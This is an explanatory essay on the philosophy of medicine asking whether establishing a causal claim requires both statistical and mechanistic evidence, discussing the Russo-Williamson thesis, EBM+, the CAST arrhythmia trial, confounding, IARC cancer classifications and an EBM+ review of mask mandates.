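# Whether causal claims require both statistical and mechanistic evidence

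## The two kinds of evidence and the question about them

Doctors, regulators and epidemiologists often have to decide whether one thing causes another, such as whether a drug prevents heart attacks or a workplace chemical causes cancer. They can draw on two kinds of evidence. Statistical evidence comes from comparing people who had the supposed cause with people who did not, and counting how often the effect followed in each group. Mechanistic evidence comes from studying how the cause might bring about the effect, including what a drug binds to, which cells respond and what happens in the body after that. Philosophers of medicine disagree about whether a causal claim needs both. Some think that good comparisons can be enough even when nobody knows how the cause works. Others think that even a solid correlation does not establish causation until there is also good reason to believe in a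 mechanism behind it.

The two kinds of evidence can point in opposite directions, as they did for a treatment given to heart attack survivors. Many survivors have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and these patients have a higher risk of sudden death. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, and doctors prescribed them in the belief that this would save lives. The *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether the treatment lowered the risk. According to the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the investigators took only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, and randomly assigned them to drug or placebo. The step that doctors understood best therefore worked in every patient who entered. Journal Watch (1991)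 reported that after ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

### Comparisons and mechanisms

The death counts in CAST are difference-making evidence, that is, evidence that an effect is more or less frequent when its supposed cause is present, other things being equal. Such evidence typically comes from studies that compare outcomes with and without the supposed cause. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the treatment at random, while in an observational study they don't intervene. Observational studies include cohort studies, which follow a group over time, and case-control studies, which compare people who already have a disease with people who don't.

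A mechanism is either the organised set of parts and activities, or the chain of events, by which a cause brings about its effect. Philosophers have meant both things by the term, and Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde (2018) distinguish them in *An Introduction to Mechanisms*. A complex-systems mechanism consists of entities and activities organised so that together they are responsible for some phenomenon, usually in a regular way. The standard example is the heart pumping blood. A mechanistic process is a path through space and time along which something travels, and it may happen only once. Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, gives the example of an artificial pacemaker, whose electrical signal runs along a lead to the heart. Medical explanations often combine the two. An explanation of a cancer might trace a pollutant's route into the body and then describe how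 the systems that normally prevent damage fail.

Mechanisms in medicine need not be purely biological. In *Mechanisms Matter*, Ratnayake (2026) discusses hospital policies under which staff wear respirators only during risky procedures. Whether such a policy protects anyone depends on how long infectious particles stay in the air and on whether a nurse can tell that a patient without symptoms is infectious.

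Mechanistic evidence is evidence that a mechanism exists or has particular features. It can come from test-tube experiments, imaging, autopsies, animal studies, simulations, well-confirmed theory or trials. A study's design therefore does not settle which kind of evidence it provides. If a randomised trial finds that encainide suppresses extra heartbeats, the result is difference-making evidence for that claim. It is also mechanistic evidence for the claim that encainide prevents death, because the extra beats are a supposed step on the way to death. What else should count as mechanistic evidence is disputed.

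Mechanistic reasoning means inferring from knowledge of a mechanism that a cause will have an effect, without directly comparing outcomes. The doctors who prescribed encainide reasoned this way, and their critics have since used CAST as a warning against it. Parkkinen and colleagues draw a narrower lesson. They argue that there was little reason to think suppressing arrhythmia was a good surrogate (a stand-in measurement) for preventing deaths, and that anyone who had examined the mechanistic evidence properly might have withheld the drugs. They admit that this is clearer in retrospect. Their point is fair, but in practice it can be hard to tell a well-supported mechanism from a merely persuasive story before deaths have been counted.

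### Confounding

Comparisons have a weakness of their own. A confounder is a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the effect, and so can produce a correlation between them where there is no causation. Suppose that coffee has no effect at all on some disease. Smoking does: 10% of smokers get the disease, against 1% of non-smokers. Suppose also that smoking inclines people to drink coffee, so that 60% of coffee drinkers smoke and only 20% of other people do. A researcher who counts cases among a thousand people of each sort will find this:

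| Group | Smokers | Non-smokers | Total cases | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 coffee drinkers | 600, with 60 cases | 400, with 4 cases | 64 | 6.4% |
| 1,000 others | 200, with 20 cases | 800, with 8 cases | 28 | 2.8% |

Coffee drinkers get the disease about 2.3 times as often as everyone else. The counts are correct, and a bigger sample would only make the figure more precise. The correlation vanishes when the researcher looks at smokers and non-smokers separately. The risk is 10% for smokers and 1% for non-smokers, whether or not they drink coffee.

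A confounder of a given size can produce only a limited correlation. If smoking were far more dangerous than this, the ratio would rise, but it could never pass 3, the ratio of the two shares of smokers (60% to 20%). A researcher who found a ratio of 20 could therefore rule out smoking as the whole explanation without knowing anything about how coffee works. This is one reason the size of a correlation matters so much to those who think comparisons can be enough.

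For this reason, when Williamson writes that cause and effect are "appropriately correlated", he means that they remain correlated after every potential confounder is taken into account. This is hard to establish because researchers can adjust only for the confounders they have thought to ask about, such as smoking. Williamson also lists ways in which two things can be correlated without confounding and without the first causing the second. The supposed effect may be the cause, or both may have risen over the same years for unrelated reasons, as diagnoses of coeliac disease and the spread of HIV did.

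### What randomisation does, and what it leaves open

Randomisation deals with confounders by breaking their link to the supposed cause. Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 volunteers, 40% of them smokers, and toss a coin for each to decide who drinks coffee. Smoking then no longer affects who drinks coffee, so each group will contain roughly 40% smokers, the expected risk in each is 4.6%, and the false association disappears. This works even if nobody measures smoking or thinks of it. The coin toss also tends to balance diet, income, genes and any other characteristics people had before the trial.

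Random assignment tends to balance the groups but doesn't guarantee it. With 50 people in each group, the share of smokers would differ between the groups by ten percentage points or more about one time in three. With 5,000 in each, that would practically never happen. Researchers can therefore make chance differences as small as their budget allows by enrolling more people.

Dropout is different because it can unbalance the groups after the coin toss. Suppose coffee disagrees with smokers, and half the smokers in the coffee group leave before anyone falls ill. If that group began with 1,000 people, 200 smokers and 600 non-smokers remain, and 26 of them fall ill. Their risk is 3.25%, against 4.6% in the other group, so coffee appears to protect people even though it neither causes nor prevents the illness. Recruiting more volunteers would not correct this bias.

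Unblinding can introduce further errors. If patients or doctors know who received the treatment, doctors may care for the treated patients differently, which Williamson lists as performance bias, or measure their outcomes differently, which is detection bias. Selective reporting can also mislead readers. If a team measures twenty unrelated outcomes of a useless drug and accepts the usual 5% risk of a false positive on each, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent effect. If it publishes only that one, readers can't tell that it measured the others. Whole trials can be reported selectively too. *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* (Jones, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) points out that pharmaceutical companies pay for many trials and have an interest in publishing the positive ones.

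Researchers can address most of these problems with larger trials, double-blinding, registering the analysis in advance, and pooling all the trials on a question. But a trial that ends after a year still cannot reveal harm that takes ten years to appear. Much of the philosophers' debate is about how much doubt remains after all these remedies, and whether knowledge of a mechanism is the right way to remove it.

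### What is being asked

People discussing this subject often confuse three questions: what causation is, what it takes to establish a causal claim, and what justifies acting on a claim before it is established.

The nature of causation is a metaphysical question, separate from the question of what evidence causal claims require. Someone who thinks a cause is just something that makes a difference to its effect may still want mechanistic evidence, because it helps to expose confounders. Williamson insists that the thesis he and Federica Russo defend is only about how people establish causal claims, although they have also used it to argue for a particular theory of causation.

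Establishing a claim, in Williamson's sense, means meeting the standards for using it as evidence when assessing other claims. This requires high confidence both that the claim is true and that further evidence will not call it into question. He does not strictly require the claim to be true, because he thinks it makes sense to say that researchers had established stress as the principal cause of stomach ulcers and that later work showed otherwise.

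Acting on a causal claim can require much less evidence than establishing it. If a precaution is easy to take, or if failing to treat would do serious harm, it may be right to act on evidence that doesn't establish the claim. The thesis's defenders and the founders of evidence-based medicine agree on this. When the Evidence-Based Medicine Working Group (1992) first set out the new approach at length in *Evidence-Based Medicine*, its members admitted that they had no definitive evidence that it made patients healthier. They recommended it on weaker evidence and a rationale that they found compelling. So a philosopher can demand a mechanism before calling a claim established without telling doctors to withhold treatment until someone finds one.

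Causal claims can also be general or single-case. A general claim is about a population, such as the claim that these drugs raise the risk of death in patients of this type. A single-case claim is about one event, such as the claim that the drug killed this patient. CAST strongly supports the general claim but is of limited help with any single case. Judging by the death rate on placebo, about 26 of the 755 treated patients would have died without the drugs, but 63 died. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the drugs must have caused at least 37 of those deaths, and more if they also saved some patients who would otherwise have died. But a doctor cannot tell from the totals which deaths the drugs caused. Williamson is mainly concerned with general claims, though he allows that the thesis may apply to single cases too.

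### The hierarchy of evidence and the 2007 thesis

Evidence-based medicine (EBM) is the movement that made comparative studies the standard basis for medical decisions. Its best-known tool is a hierarchy of evidence, which usually puts systematic reviews of randomised trials at the top, then single trials, then observational studies, with mechanistic reasoning and expert opinion near the bottom. Williamson reproduces a teaching version that puts animal and test-tube research below opinion. The ranking holds only if all else is equal, and Jones and colleagues note that it rarely is. An observational study may, for example, be far larger than the trial that outranks it.

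The founders were reacting against medicine that relied on authority. Senior doctors based their advice on experience and on an understanding of how the body works, and both could mislead. A doctor who treats a few dozen patients cannot detect a small difference in outcomes, and a patient who recovers after a treatment might have recovered without it. Jones and colleagues quote the philosopher Miriam Solomon, who argues that accounts of mechanisms are nearly always incomplete but seem complete. A mechanism that nobody has described may cancel the expected effect.

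A standard example is doctors' advice to lay babies on their fronts, which they gave because they thought a baby on its back might choke on vomit. Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005), in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, found that observational studies had already linked front sleeping to sudden infant death by 1970. The pooled odds of sudden infant death were nearly three times as high for babies on their fronts as for those on their backs, though the lower end of the confidence interval was 1.15. The advice lasted until about 1990, and Parkkinen and colleagues estimate that tens of thousands of deaths were avoidable. The comparisons doctors neglected were observational, so the case supports comparing outcomes in general more than randomised trials in particular.

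The Working Group called the study of mechanisms a "necessary but insufficient" guide to practice, and expected doctors to use it in judging whether a trial's results applied to a particular patient. But when the group listed what to ask of a study of a treatment, it included only whether the researchers had assigned patients at random and whether they had accounted for all of them at the end, with no question about mechanisms.

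In 2007 Russo and Williamson proposed that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires establishing both that the supposed cause and effect are correlated and that some mechanism accounts for the correlation. EBM+, a programme that grew out of this thesis, would have reviewers assess mechanistic studies alongside comparative ones. The orthodox reply within evidence-based medicine (EBM) is that good enough comparative studies can establish a causal claim by themselves. In *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, Broadbent (2011) describes a similar attitude among epidemiologists as the "black box stance", the view that they can and should infer causes without investigating mechanisms. He thinks discovering mechanisms is "a good goal, but a lousy method" (quoted by Jones and colleagues). Jeremy Howick, another philosopher of medicine, mostly accepts EBM's low ranking of mechanistic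 reasoning but thinks it can provide strong evidence in certain well-defined cases. Others accept both kinds of evidence but think either can support a causal claim without the other.

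## The case that both kinds are required

Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argued that causal claims in medicine rest on "evidence both of physical mechanisms, and of probabilistic dependencies". Philosophers now call this the Russo-Williamson thesis. Its defenders have reworded it several times, and critics have sometimes attacked a stronger claim than its defenders now make.

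The original wording could mean either that researchers need two kinds of study or that they need to show two things. The philosopher Phyllis Illari pointed out this ambiguity in 2011, and the defenders have since made clear that they mean the second. Clarke, Gillies and colleagues wrote in *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy* (2013) that to establish that A causes B, "one normally needs to establish two things", the correlation and a mechanism that can account for it. Other versions have "typically" instead of "normally". Shan and Williamson give the fullest statement in *Evidential Pluralism in the Social Sciences* (2023), where they call the developed thesis Evidential Pluralism and add advice about which studies reviewers should assess. Jones and colleagues (2026) left the hedge out of their short version, though probably only for brevity.

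The hedge allows for some awkward cases. If a patient takes lethal doses of two poisons at once, neither dose makes a difference to whether he dies, so there is no correlation among such patients. And if the supposed cause is something that didn't happen, such as a doctor's failure to treat a patient who then develops a blood clot, no chain of events can run from it to the effect. Williamson sets these cases aside, partly because causation in them is not hard to establish in practice. But they are less unusual than they look. Scurvy, for example, is caused by a lack of vitamin C, and most doctors would say they understand its mechanism well.

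### The argument from rival explanations

The main argument for the thesis goes like this:

1. If researchers observe a correlation between A and B, A may be causing B, but bias, confounding, chance or a non-causal link may also explain it.
2. If A does cause B, some mechanism produces B from A.
3. All the mechanisms linking A to B, including any that work against the effect, must together account for the size of the correlation.
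4. So, to establish that A causes B, researchers must establish both the correlation and the existence of suitable mechanisms.

Correlations have many possible explanations, of which non-causal links are perhaps the least familiar. For example, Clarke and colleagues note that phthisis, consumption and scrofula were correlated because all three names referred to tuberculosis. Doctors could see this only after they learned more about how the disease works.

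The number of rival explanations that survive once researchers have established a correlation is more open to dispute, because it depends on which confounders they have to allow for. Shan and Williamson count only *potential* confounders, meaning factors that researchers could reasonably suspect on current evidence. They chose this weaker requirement because having to exclude unforeseeable confounders as well would rule out almost every study except the largest randomised trials. But the choice also helps their argument, since an unforeseen confounder is one of the main things that a mechanism is supposed to exclude. Someone who thinks that a good trial already excludes it has much less need of a mechanism. Links of meaning would remain, but researchers can often find those by checking how they defined their variables.

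In medicine, it is hard to deny that a real cause must work through some mechanism, except in cases that involve absences. Hardly anyone thinks a drug could prevent heart attacks without doing anything in the body.

On this view, the mechanism must be able to account for the size of the correlation. Suppose that 6% of workers who handle a solvent develop a liver disease, compared with 2% of other workers, and that the amount of solvent reaching the liver could add at most half a percentage point to the risk. Something else must then explain at least 3.5 percentage points of the difference. Shan and Williamson argue that if a rival explanation accounts for most of a correlation, it becomes more plausible that it accounts for all of it. Researchers therefore couldn't claim to have established that the solvent causes the disease, although it could still have a small effect.

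### Does anyone have to find the mechanism?

The argument is weakest at its last step. If A causes B, then a mechanism exists, so anyone who has established causation can conclude that there is a mechanism. It doesn't follow that they needed evidence of the mechanism to establish causation. Similarly, a letter on the doormat must have got there somehow, but you can establish that it is there without finding out how it arrived.

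Williamson accepts much of this. He describes how comparative studies could establish a causal claim by themselves. Researchers would need enough independent, high-quality studies, most of them agreeing, and the studies would have to find a large correlation. Researchers would also have to rule out selective searching through outcomes, unrelated trends and non-causal links, and have no other reason to doubt that a mechanism exists. The only explanations left would be that A causes B or B causes A. Either way, some mechanism must connect them, and the order of events may settle which is the cause. The researchers would then have established that a mechanism exists without knowing anything about how it works.

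The thesis does not require separate evidence of a mechanism, let alone a description of one. It is therefore weaker than the "mechanistic stance" that Broadbent discusses in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, which allows researchers to infer causation only if they have identified the mechanism. The EBM+ blog post *What do we need to establish about a mechanism?* (2015) takes a position in between. Establishing that some mechanism exists is often enough, but sometimes a causal claim will not be credible until researchers know the mechanism's details.

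The concession makes the thesis hard to refute, because any set of trials good enough to establish causation will, by the same reasoning, also establish that a mechanism exists. A critic can fairly ask what the thesis rules out.

Part of Williamson's answer is that, in practice, comparative studies very rarely meet all his conditions. In the evaluations of the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which judges whether substances and exposures cause cancer, he found perhaps one case that did, concerning mists from strong inorganic acids. But good trials are especially scarce in this field, because nobody can ethically assign people at random to breathe a suspected carcinogen. Drug trials may meet his conditions more often, but we can't tell from his evidence how often.

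Williamson also uses IARC's review of mobile phones to illustrate the thesis. The largest study had found a correlation between the heaviest phone use and certain cancers, as had another large study, from Sweden, but the evidence for a mechanism was weak. On his account, IARC considered chance or bias the most likely explanation, and neither established causation nor ruled it out. This fits the thesis well, but neither study was a randomised trial, so a critic who trusts only good trials would have reached the same verdict without asking about mechanisms.

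In 2001 Leibovici reported a randomised trial in which hospital patients with bloodstream infections had shorter stays and fevers if someone had prayed for them. The patients had been ill between 1990 and 1996, and the prayers took place in 2000. Williamson thinks readers should reject the effect because established science rules out a mechanism for it, and he argues that evidence-based medicine cannot explain why they should, since it ranks such considerations below any trial. A defender of trials could reply that one surprising result calls for another trial, or that causes don't come after their effects, which we know without studying any particular mechanism. Still, most readers would reject the result before anyone repeated the trial, relying on knowledge that didn't come from it.

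### How studies bear on a causal claim

Williamson and his co-authors set out their view in a diagram. The causal claim is at the top. Below it are the two claims that researchers need to establish: that A and B are correlated, and that a mechanism links them. Studies are at the bottom, with arrows running up to the claims they support. Both comparative and mechanistic studies can support either of the two middle claims.

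A case that Clarke and colleagues describe illustrates the arrows. In 1892 Hamburg had a serious outbreak of cholera, while the neighbouring city of Altona was nearly free of it. Altona lay downstream and received Hamburg's sewage, but it filtered its drinking water slowly through sand and Hamburg did not. Robert Koch, who had isolated the cholera bacterium in 1884, proposed that the sand removed it. Bacterial counts before and after filtering supported his proposal.

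| Evidence | What it supports | In the cholera case |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative studies | The correlation | Altona filtered its water and had far less cholera |
| Comparative studies, indirectly | The existence of a mechanism | Altona took in Hamburg's sewage, so cleaner river water could not explain the difference |
| Mechanistic studies | Particular features of a mechanism | Bacterial counts fell after filtering |
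| Particular features of a mechanism | The existence of a mechanism | If the bacterium causes cholera, removing it would prevent the disease |
| Particular features of a mechanism, sometimes | The correlation | Other cities that filter their water should also have less cholera |

Randomised trials matter most for inferring a mechanism indirectly, from comparisons. They make unforeseen confounders less likely, which makes it more likely that the result is due to something the treatment does.

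Inferring a correlation from a mechanism is more controversial. Shan and Williamson illustrate it with parachutes. Nobody has needed a randomised trial to establish that parachutes save lives, because people understand how they work and have seen enough falls with and without them. Williamson makes the same argument about ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, used to treat newborn babies with failing lungs. Observational studies suggested that it raised survival from about 20% to about 80%. Researchers still ran at least five randomised trials, and babies in the control groups died. Williamson thinks the trials were arguably unnecessary, because doctors already understood the mechanism so well. That may be right, but the size of the difference was also much of the reason to believe that ECMO worked. For a confounder to explain a fourfold rise in survival, it would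 have to be at least four times as common among the treated babies.

The diagram also helps separate two parts of Evidential Pluralism. *Object pluralism* is the claim that researchers must establish both a correlation and a mechanism. *Study pluralism* is the advice that reviewers should normally assess both comparative and mechanistic studies, where available. One can accept either without the other. A reviewer might find laboratory work useful while denying that causal claims always need a mechanism. Or she might think every causal claim needs a mechanism, but that a large enough set of trials can establish that one exists.

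Shan and Williamson say that Jeremy Howick overlooks this distinction in his criticism of the thesis, because he takes the thesis to require both kinds of study. They allow exceptions even to study pluralism. If comparative studies would establish causation on their own, reviewers need not also review mechanistic studies unless some specific hypothesis about the mechanism could overturn the result. Williamson (2021), in *The feasibility and malleability of EBM+*, likewise recommends a full review of mechanistic studies only where comparative studies fail to establish causation by themselves.

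### Why a mechanism is not enough by itself

Defenders of the thesis also insist that researchers cannot establish causation from a mechanism alone. A real mechanism may make no overall difference because another mechanism cancels it. Clarke and colleagues call this the masking problem, and take an example from the philosopher Daniel Steel. Exercise burns calories, which tends to make people thinner, but it also makes them hungry, and eating more tends to make them fatter. If a run burns 300 calories and the runner then eats 300 more than usual, the two effects cancel. A physiologist could describe both mechanisms correctly and still not know whether a programme of exercise would make people lose weight. The simplest way to find out is to compare the weights of people who exercise and people who don't.

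The unnoticed mechanism is the more worrying one. Researchers might correctly trace every step from an antibiotic to the death of the bacteria and then to the patient's recovery without showing that the drug does nothing else.

Even a single mechanism can be too complicated to predict from. The drug dalcetrapib raises HDL, a type of particle that carries cholesterol in the blood. People with a lot of HDL relative to LDL, another such particle, have less heart disease. According to Clarke and colleagues, early trials confirmed that the drug raised HDL and found that patients taking it had slightly less fatty build-up in their arteries. Investigators then ran a large trial that counted cases of heart disease, but stopped it in May 2012 because they could find no benefit. Clarke and colleagues think it likely that other pathways connecting HDL with heart disease matter more than the direct one.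 If so, the drug had no benefit to mask, because the expected link between raising HDL and preventing disease did not exist. The arrhythmia drugs in CAST are a better candidate for masking, because they did suppress the extra heartbeats, but their other effects outweighed any benefit from this.

Both possibilities count against relying on mechanistic reasoning, and defenders of evidence-based medicine would agree. They disagree with the thesis only about whether a good comparison also needs mechanistic evidence to support it.

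### How the two kinds support each other

Clarke and colleagues compare the two kinds of evidence to the materials in reinforced concrete. Concrete resists compression but cracks under tension, while steel is strong under tension, so the combination is stronger than either alone. Statistical comparisons are vulnerable to confounding and non-causal correlations, which knowledge of a mechanism can expose. Mechanistic evidence is vulnerable to masking and complexity, which a comparison can expose by measuring the overall effect. Williamson, quoted by Jones and colleagues, calls the two kinds of study "better than independent witnesses" for this reason. Two ordinary witnesses may both have poor eyesight, but the two kinds of study tend to go wrong in different ways.

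Clarke and colleagues find the same pattern in the history of medicine. In the cholera case, the comparison came first. Koch's opponent Max von Pettenkofer rejected filtration as the explanation, and Koch's view became generally accepted only after the bacterial counts.

The order was reversed for anthrax. In 1863 the French scientist Casimir Davaine suggested that a microbe caused the disease, but others pointed to apparent cases in which they could not find it. Koch showed in 1876 that the microbe formed long-lived spores, which explained why cattle nearly always caught anthrax in certain fields. Louis Pasteur then showed that the apparent exceptions were a different disease. Doubts remained until 1881, when Pasteur and his colleagues divided 50 sheep at random, vaccinated half and injected them all with anthrax. All 25 unvaccinated sheep died of it. Of the vaccinated sheep, 24 stayed healthy,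 and the other died from complications of pregnancy.

These histories are better evidence of what persuaded people than of what should have persuaded them. Pettenkofer may have been wrong to remain unpersuaded by the comparison between Hamburg and Altona. Pasteur's result would have been strong evidence that the vaccine worked even if nobody had known what a microbe was. Clarke and colleagues rightly point out that Pasteur's team needed to understand anthrax to make the vaccine and set up the trial, but needing knowledge to invent a treatment is different from needing it to show that the treatment works.

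The two kinds of evidence can also appear to support each other when the causal claim is false. Researchers often look for a mechanism because they have already seen a correlation, and in something as complicated as the human body they can usually find a candidate. If a confounder produced the correlation, a persuasive but false mechanism will make the mistaken claim look better supported. Clarke and colleagues recognise that stories about mechanisms can be too convincing, citing bloodletting as an example, and they insist on evidence that the mechanism exists. The value of combining the two kinds of evidence therefore depends heavily on how strictly reviewers judge mechanistic evidence.

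### Whether the thesis depends on a theory of causality

Clarke and colleagues also argue that both kinds of evidence are required because people use causal claims to predict, control and explain. Prediction and control require a correlation, since nobody can prevent a disease by removing something that makes no difference to it. A good explanation, they argue, requires a mechanism. This gives doctors a reason to want both kinds of evidence, but it doesn't show that they need both before calling something a cause, since a doctor who knows that a drug prevents strokes can use it without knowing how it works.

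The same three uses are central to Williamson's epistemic theory of causality, a theory of what causal claims mean. Russo and Williamson (2010), in *Epistemic Causality and Evidence-Based Medicine*, argue that to make a causal claim in medicine is to say which diagnoses, prognoses and other inferences are appropriate, not to describe a physical relation comparable to distance or gravitational attraction. Shan and Williamson compare this with the Bayesian view of probability, in which calling rain 70% likely expresses a degree of belief. The theory still allows for causal facts, which are whatever the best possible methods of causal enquiry would establish given complete evidence about every particular event.

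Russo and Williamson originally used their thesis to argue for this theory. They reasoned that if causation were only a matter of making a difference, the right sort of correlation would establish it, and researchers could ignore mechanisms. If it were only a matter of mechanisms, researchers could ignore correlations. Since researchers can ignore neither, causation must be something else. It can't be both together, because of the cases of the poisoned patient and the untreated blood clot.

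The argument moves too quickly from what causation is to what counts as evidence for it. A fever is a raised body temperature, but shivering can be evidence of one. So someone could accept the thesis, reject the epistemic theory and still hold that causes are just difference-makers. Shan and Williamson allow for this, and leave the nature of causality open in their book.

Shan and Williamson cannot, however, be neutral about whether "cause" has a single meaning. Some philosophers think it has several, one concerned with differences in outcomes and another with mechanisms. If they are right, a trial and a laboratory experiment may support two different claims, and no single claim would need both. Shan and Williamson reply that people don't normally treat the word as ambiguous, or ask a scientist which meaning she intends when she says that one thing causes another.

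## How evidence-based medicine plus would weigh mechanisms

If a causal claim needs both a correlation and a mechanism, reviewers need a way to judge evidence of mechanisms as strictly as they judge trials. Parkkinen and colleagues (2018) propose one in *Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms in Medicine*, and it is the core of EBM+. They accept the principles of evidence-based medicine that reviewers should make all the key evidence explicit and use explicit methods to assess it. They object that expert committees already rely on mechanistic evidence through their members' opinions, where nobody else can check it.

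### The procedure

Reviewers first state precisely which people the claim covers, what treatment or exposure those people receive, how much of it they receive, and how researchers measure the outcome. They then ask whether comparative studies alone settle the claim, and they can stop if the answer is yes.

If not, they write down specific hypotheses about the mechanism. For ACE inhibitors, which treat high blood pressure, the hypothesis is that the drug blocks an enzyme the body uses to make angiotensin II, a hormone that narrows blood vessels. Each hypothesis suggests questions for a literature search, such as whether the drug binds to the enzyme and whether levels of the hormone then fall. These searches are harder than searches for trials because mechanistic studies take many forms and databases index them less systematically.

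Next, reviewers grade each study's methods, how well the team carried them out, and the results. They ask how well scientists understand a method and how closely the experimental system resembles a human being. These criteria often conflict, since a monkey is much more like a patient than a dish of cells is, but scientists understand it much less well. Reviewers also check whether the team guarded against the usual errors of its method, whether independent methods give the same answer, and whether the mechanism still works when conditions change. Parkkinen and colleagues offer no formula for combining these assessments, and describe their tools as "an aid to judgement, rather than a replacement for it".

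Finally, reviewers give the correlation and the mechanism a status each, using this scale:

| Status | What the evidence must be like |
|---|---|
| Established | High-quality evidence warrants high confidence in the claim |
| Provisionally established | Moderate-quality evidence warrants high confidence in the claim |
| Arguable | Evidence of at least moderate quality clearly favours the claim, or low-quality evidence warrants high confidence in it |
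| Speculative | None of the other descriptions fits |
| Arguably false | As for "arguable", but the evidence counts against the claim |
| Provisionally ruled out | Moderate-quality evidence warrants high confidence that the claim is false |
| Ruled out | High-quality evidence warrants high confidence that the claim is false |

The causal claim gets the lower of the statuses given to the correlation and the mechanism. If the correlation is established but the mechanism is only arguable, the causal claim is arguable. If the correlation is arguable and reviewers have provisionally ruled out any mechanism, they provisionally rule out the causal claim too.

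Under this rule, if a reviewer calls a drug's mechanism speculative, the reviewer must also call its effect speculative. Parkkinen and colleagues say it would be a mistake to reach that verdict just because laboratory research has found almost nothing about how the drug works. If many good trials agree, those trials are also evidence that some mechanism exists. This is sensible, but it means that for a well-tested drug the judgement about the mechanism adds little to the judgement about the correlation.

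In another way the rule is lenient, because two claims are usually less likely to be true together than the less likely of them is alone, and never more likely. If each has a 90% chance of being true and the doubts about them are unrelated, the chance that both are true is 81%. In practice the doubts overlap, because the same studies often bear on both claims, but they rarely overlap completely.

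### Why confidence has to be stable

In this scheme, the quality of evidence depends on how likely further research is to change reviewers' confidence significantly. It ranges from high, if such a change is highly unlikely, to very low, if it is highly likely.

Parkkinen and colleagues give the example of reviewers who are 75% confident in a claim and then learn that a further study will move their confidence by 25 percentage points, though they don't know in which direction. The study will leave them either certain or undecided, and their current confidence implies that they think the two outcomes equally likely. It would be odd to treat the claim as settled and build other conclusions on it while waiting for that study.

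The idea of grading evidence by whether further research is likely to change the verdict comes from GRADE, a widely used system for grading medical evidence. GRADE's developers later dropped it because some research will never be done. If a trial would be unethical, for example, further research is unlikely to change anyone's mind simply because there won't be any. Parkkinen and colleagues reply that the test should be whether further research could in principle change the verdict. This seems right, since otherwise banning research on a question would improve the evidence about it.

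### How IARC combines its evidence

IARC, the cancer agency, was combining different kinds of evidence before EBM+ existed. Jones and colleagues describe its current method, which they consider broadly in line with their own. For each exposure, IARC convenes a working group of experts, who divide into four subgroups. One describes the exposure and where people are likely to encounter it. The other three review studies of cancer in humans, studies of cancer in experimental animals, and mechanistic evidence.

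The human and animal subgroups each decide whether their evidence for a cancer risk is sufficient, limited or inadequate, or whether it suggests that the exposure does not cause cancer. The mechanistic subgroup calls its evidence strong, limited or inadequate. The whole working group then uses a fixed table to convert these grades into one of four classes:

- Group 1: carcinogenic to humans
- Group 2A: probably carcinogenic to humans
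- Group 2B: possibly carcinogenic to humans
- Group 3: not classifiable

The classes rank the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger.

Sufficient evidence in humans puts an exposure in Group 1. An exposure can also reach Group 1 with only limited evidence in humans if the evidence in animals is sufficient and the mechanistic evidence is strong. IARC's rules also require that the strong mechanistic evidence come from exposed people, not only from animals or cultured cells, a condition that Jones and colleagues leave out of their summary.

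The first route to Group 1 requires no particular grade from the mechanistic subgroup, which is a problem for anyone who cites IARC in support of the Russo-Williamson thesis. A defender could appeal to Williamson's concession about very good comparative studies, but then the mechanistic subgroup's work would not be essential in these cases.

Mechanistic evidence matters more when the human studies are weak. According to its list of classifications, IARC raised acrylamide, an industrial chemical, from Group 2B ("possibly" carcinogenic) to Group 2A ("probably" carcinogenic) in 1994. Evidence about how acrylamide might cause cancer supported the change, but did not move it to the top class.

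Benzo[a]pyrene, a compound in soot and tobacco smoke, had by 1973 produced tumours in all eight species for which IARC had data, including mice, monkeys and newts. But people encounter it only in mixtures, so comparing exposed and unexposed people cannot easily separate its effects from those of the other compounds. The agency eventually moved it from Group 2A to Group 1, relying on the animal studies and on evidence that the same mechanism operates in people.

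### The review of face-mask mandates

Jones and colleagues also report on a proof-of-concept EBM+ review, published in 2025, in which Trofimov and Williamson assessed whether laws requiring masks in public reduced symptomatic Covid-19 infections, and so hospital admissions and deaths.

The reviewers assessed the correlation using studies such as an analysis of all 50 US states and a comparison of 188 countries. These linked mandates with fewer infections. They called the correlation established, but also examined the mechanism because some confounding might remain.

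The mechanism had two links. The first was that mandates lead more people to wear masks. Surveys in five cities supported this, as did a US study of about 110,000 people, in which mask wearing was three times as common under local mandates. The reviewers called this link provisionally established, because the studies covered too few countries. The second link was that wearing masks reduces transmission, and here the evidence was more mixed:

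| Evidence on whether masks reduce transmission | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cochrane review of 18 trials | Little or no difference | Only one trial had a low risk of bias throughout |
| Rapid review of 4 trials and 71 observational studies | Masks reduce transmission | High risk of bias in the trials, and critical risk in most of the other studies |
| Comparison of 196 countries | Supports wearing masks | Possible confounding |
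| Laboratory experiment | The virus can stay infectious in air for hours | Airborne virus is hard to sample |

The reviewers called this link established. A mechanism is only as well established as its least established link, so the full mechanism was provisionally established. They then argued that the correlation was strong enough to establish that *some* suitable mechanism existed, and concluded that mandates worked.

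A review of trials alone would have considered much less evidence. The Cochrane review found that masks made little or no difference, and Jones and colleagues argue convincingly that this result is inconclusive. Most of the review's trials took place before the pandemic, and they tested whether masks protect the wearer, not whether they protect other people. The EBM+ review could also consider evidence about the law, including whether people obeyed it.

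But "established" seems too strong. The reviewers used the comparative studies to strengthen their verdict on the mechanism, and the mechanistic studies to strengthen their verdict on the correlation. This works well if the two sets of studies have different sources of error. Here, though, much of the mechanistic evidence was observational, and most of the observational studies in the rapid review were at critical risk of bias, largely because they did not account for other public health measures. Governments that required masks often also closed schools or shops, which could bias both sets of studies in the same direction.

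The review was also a demonstration, with no systematic search and no formal tools for rating bias. Greenhalgh and colleagues, including both original reviewers, have registered a fuller review.

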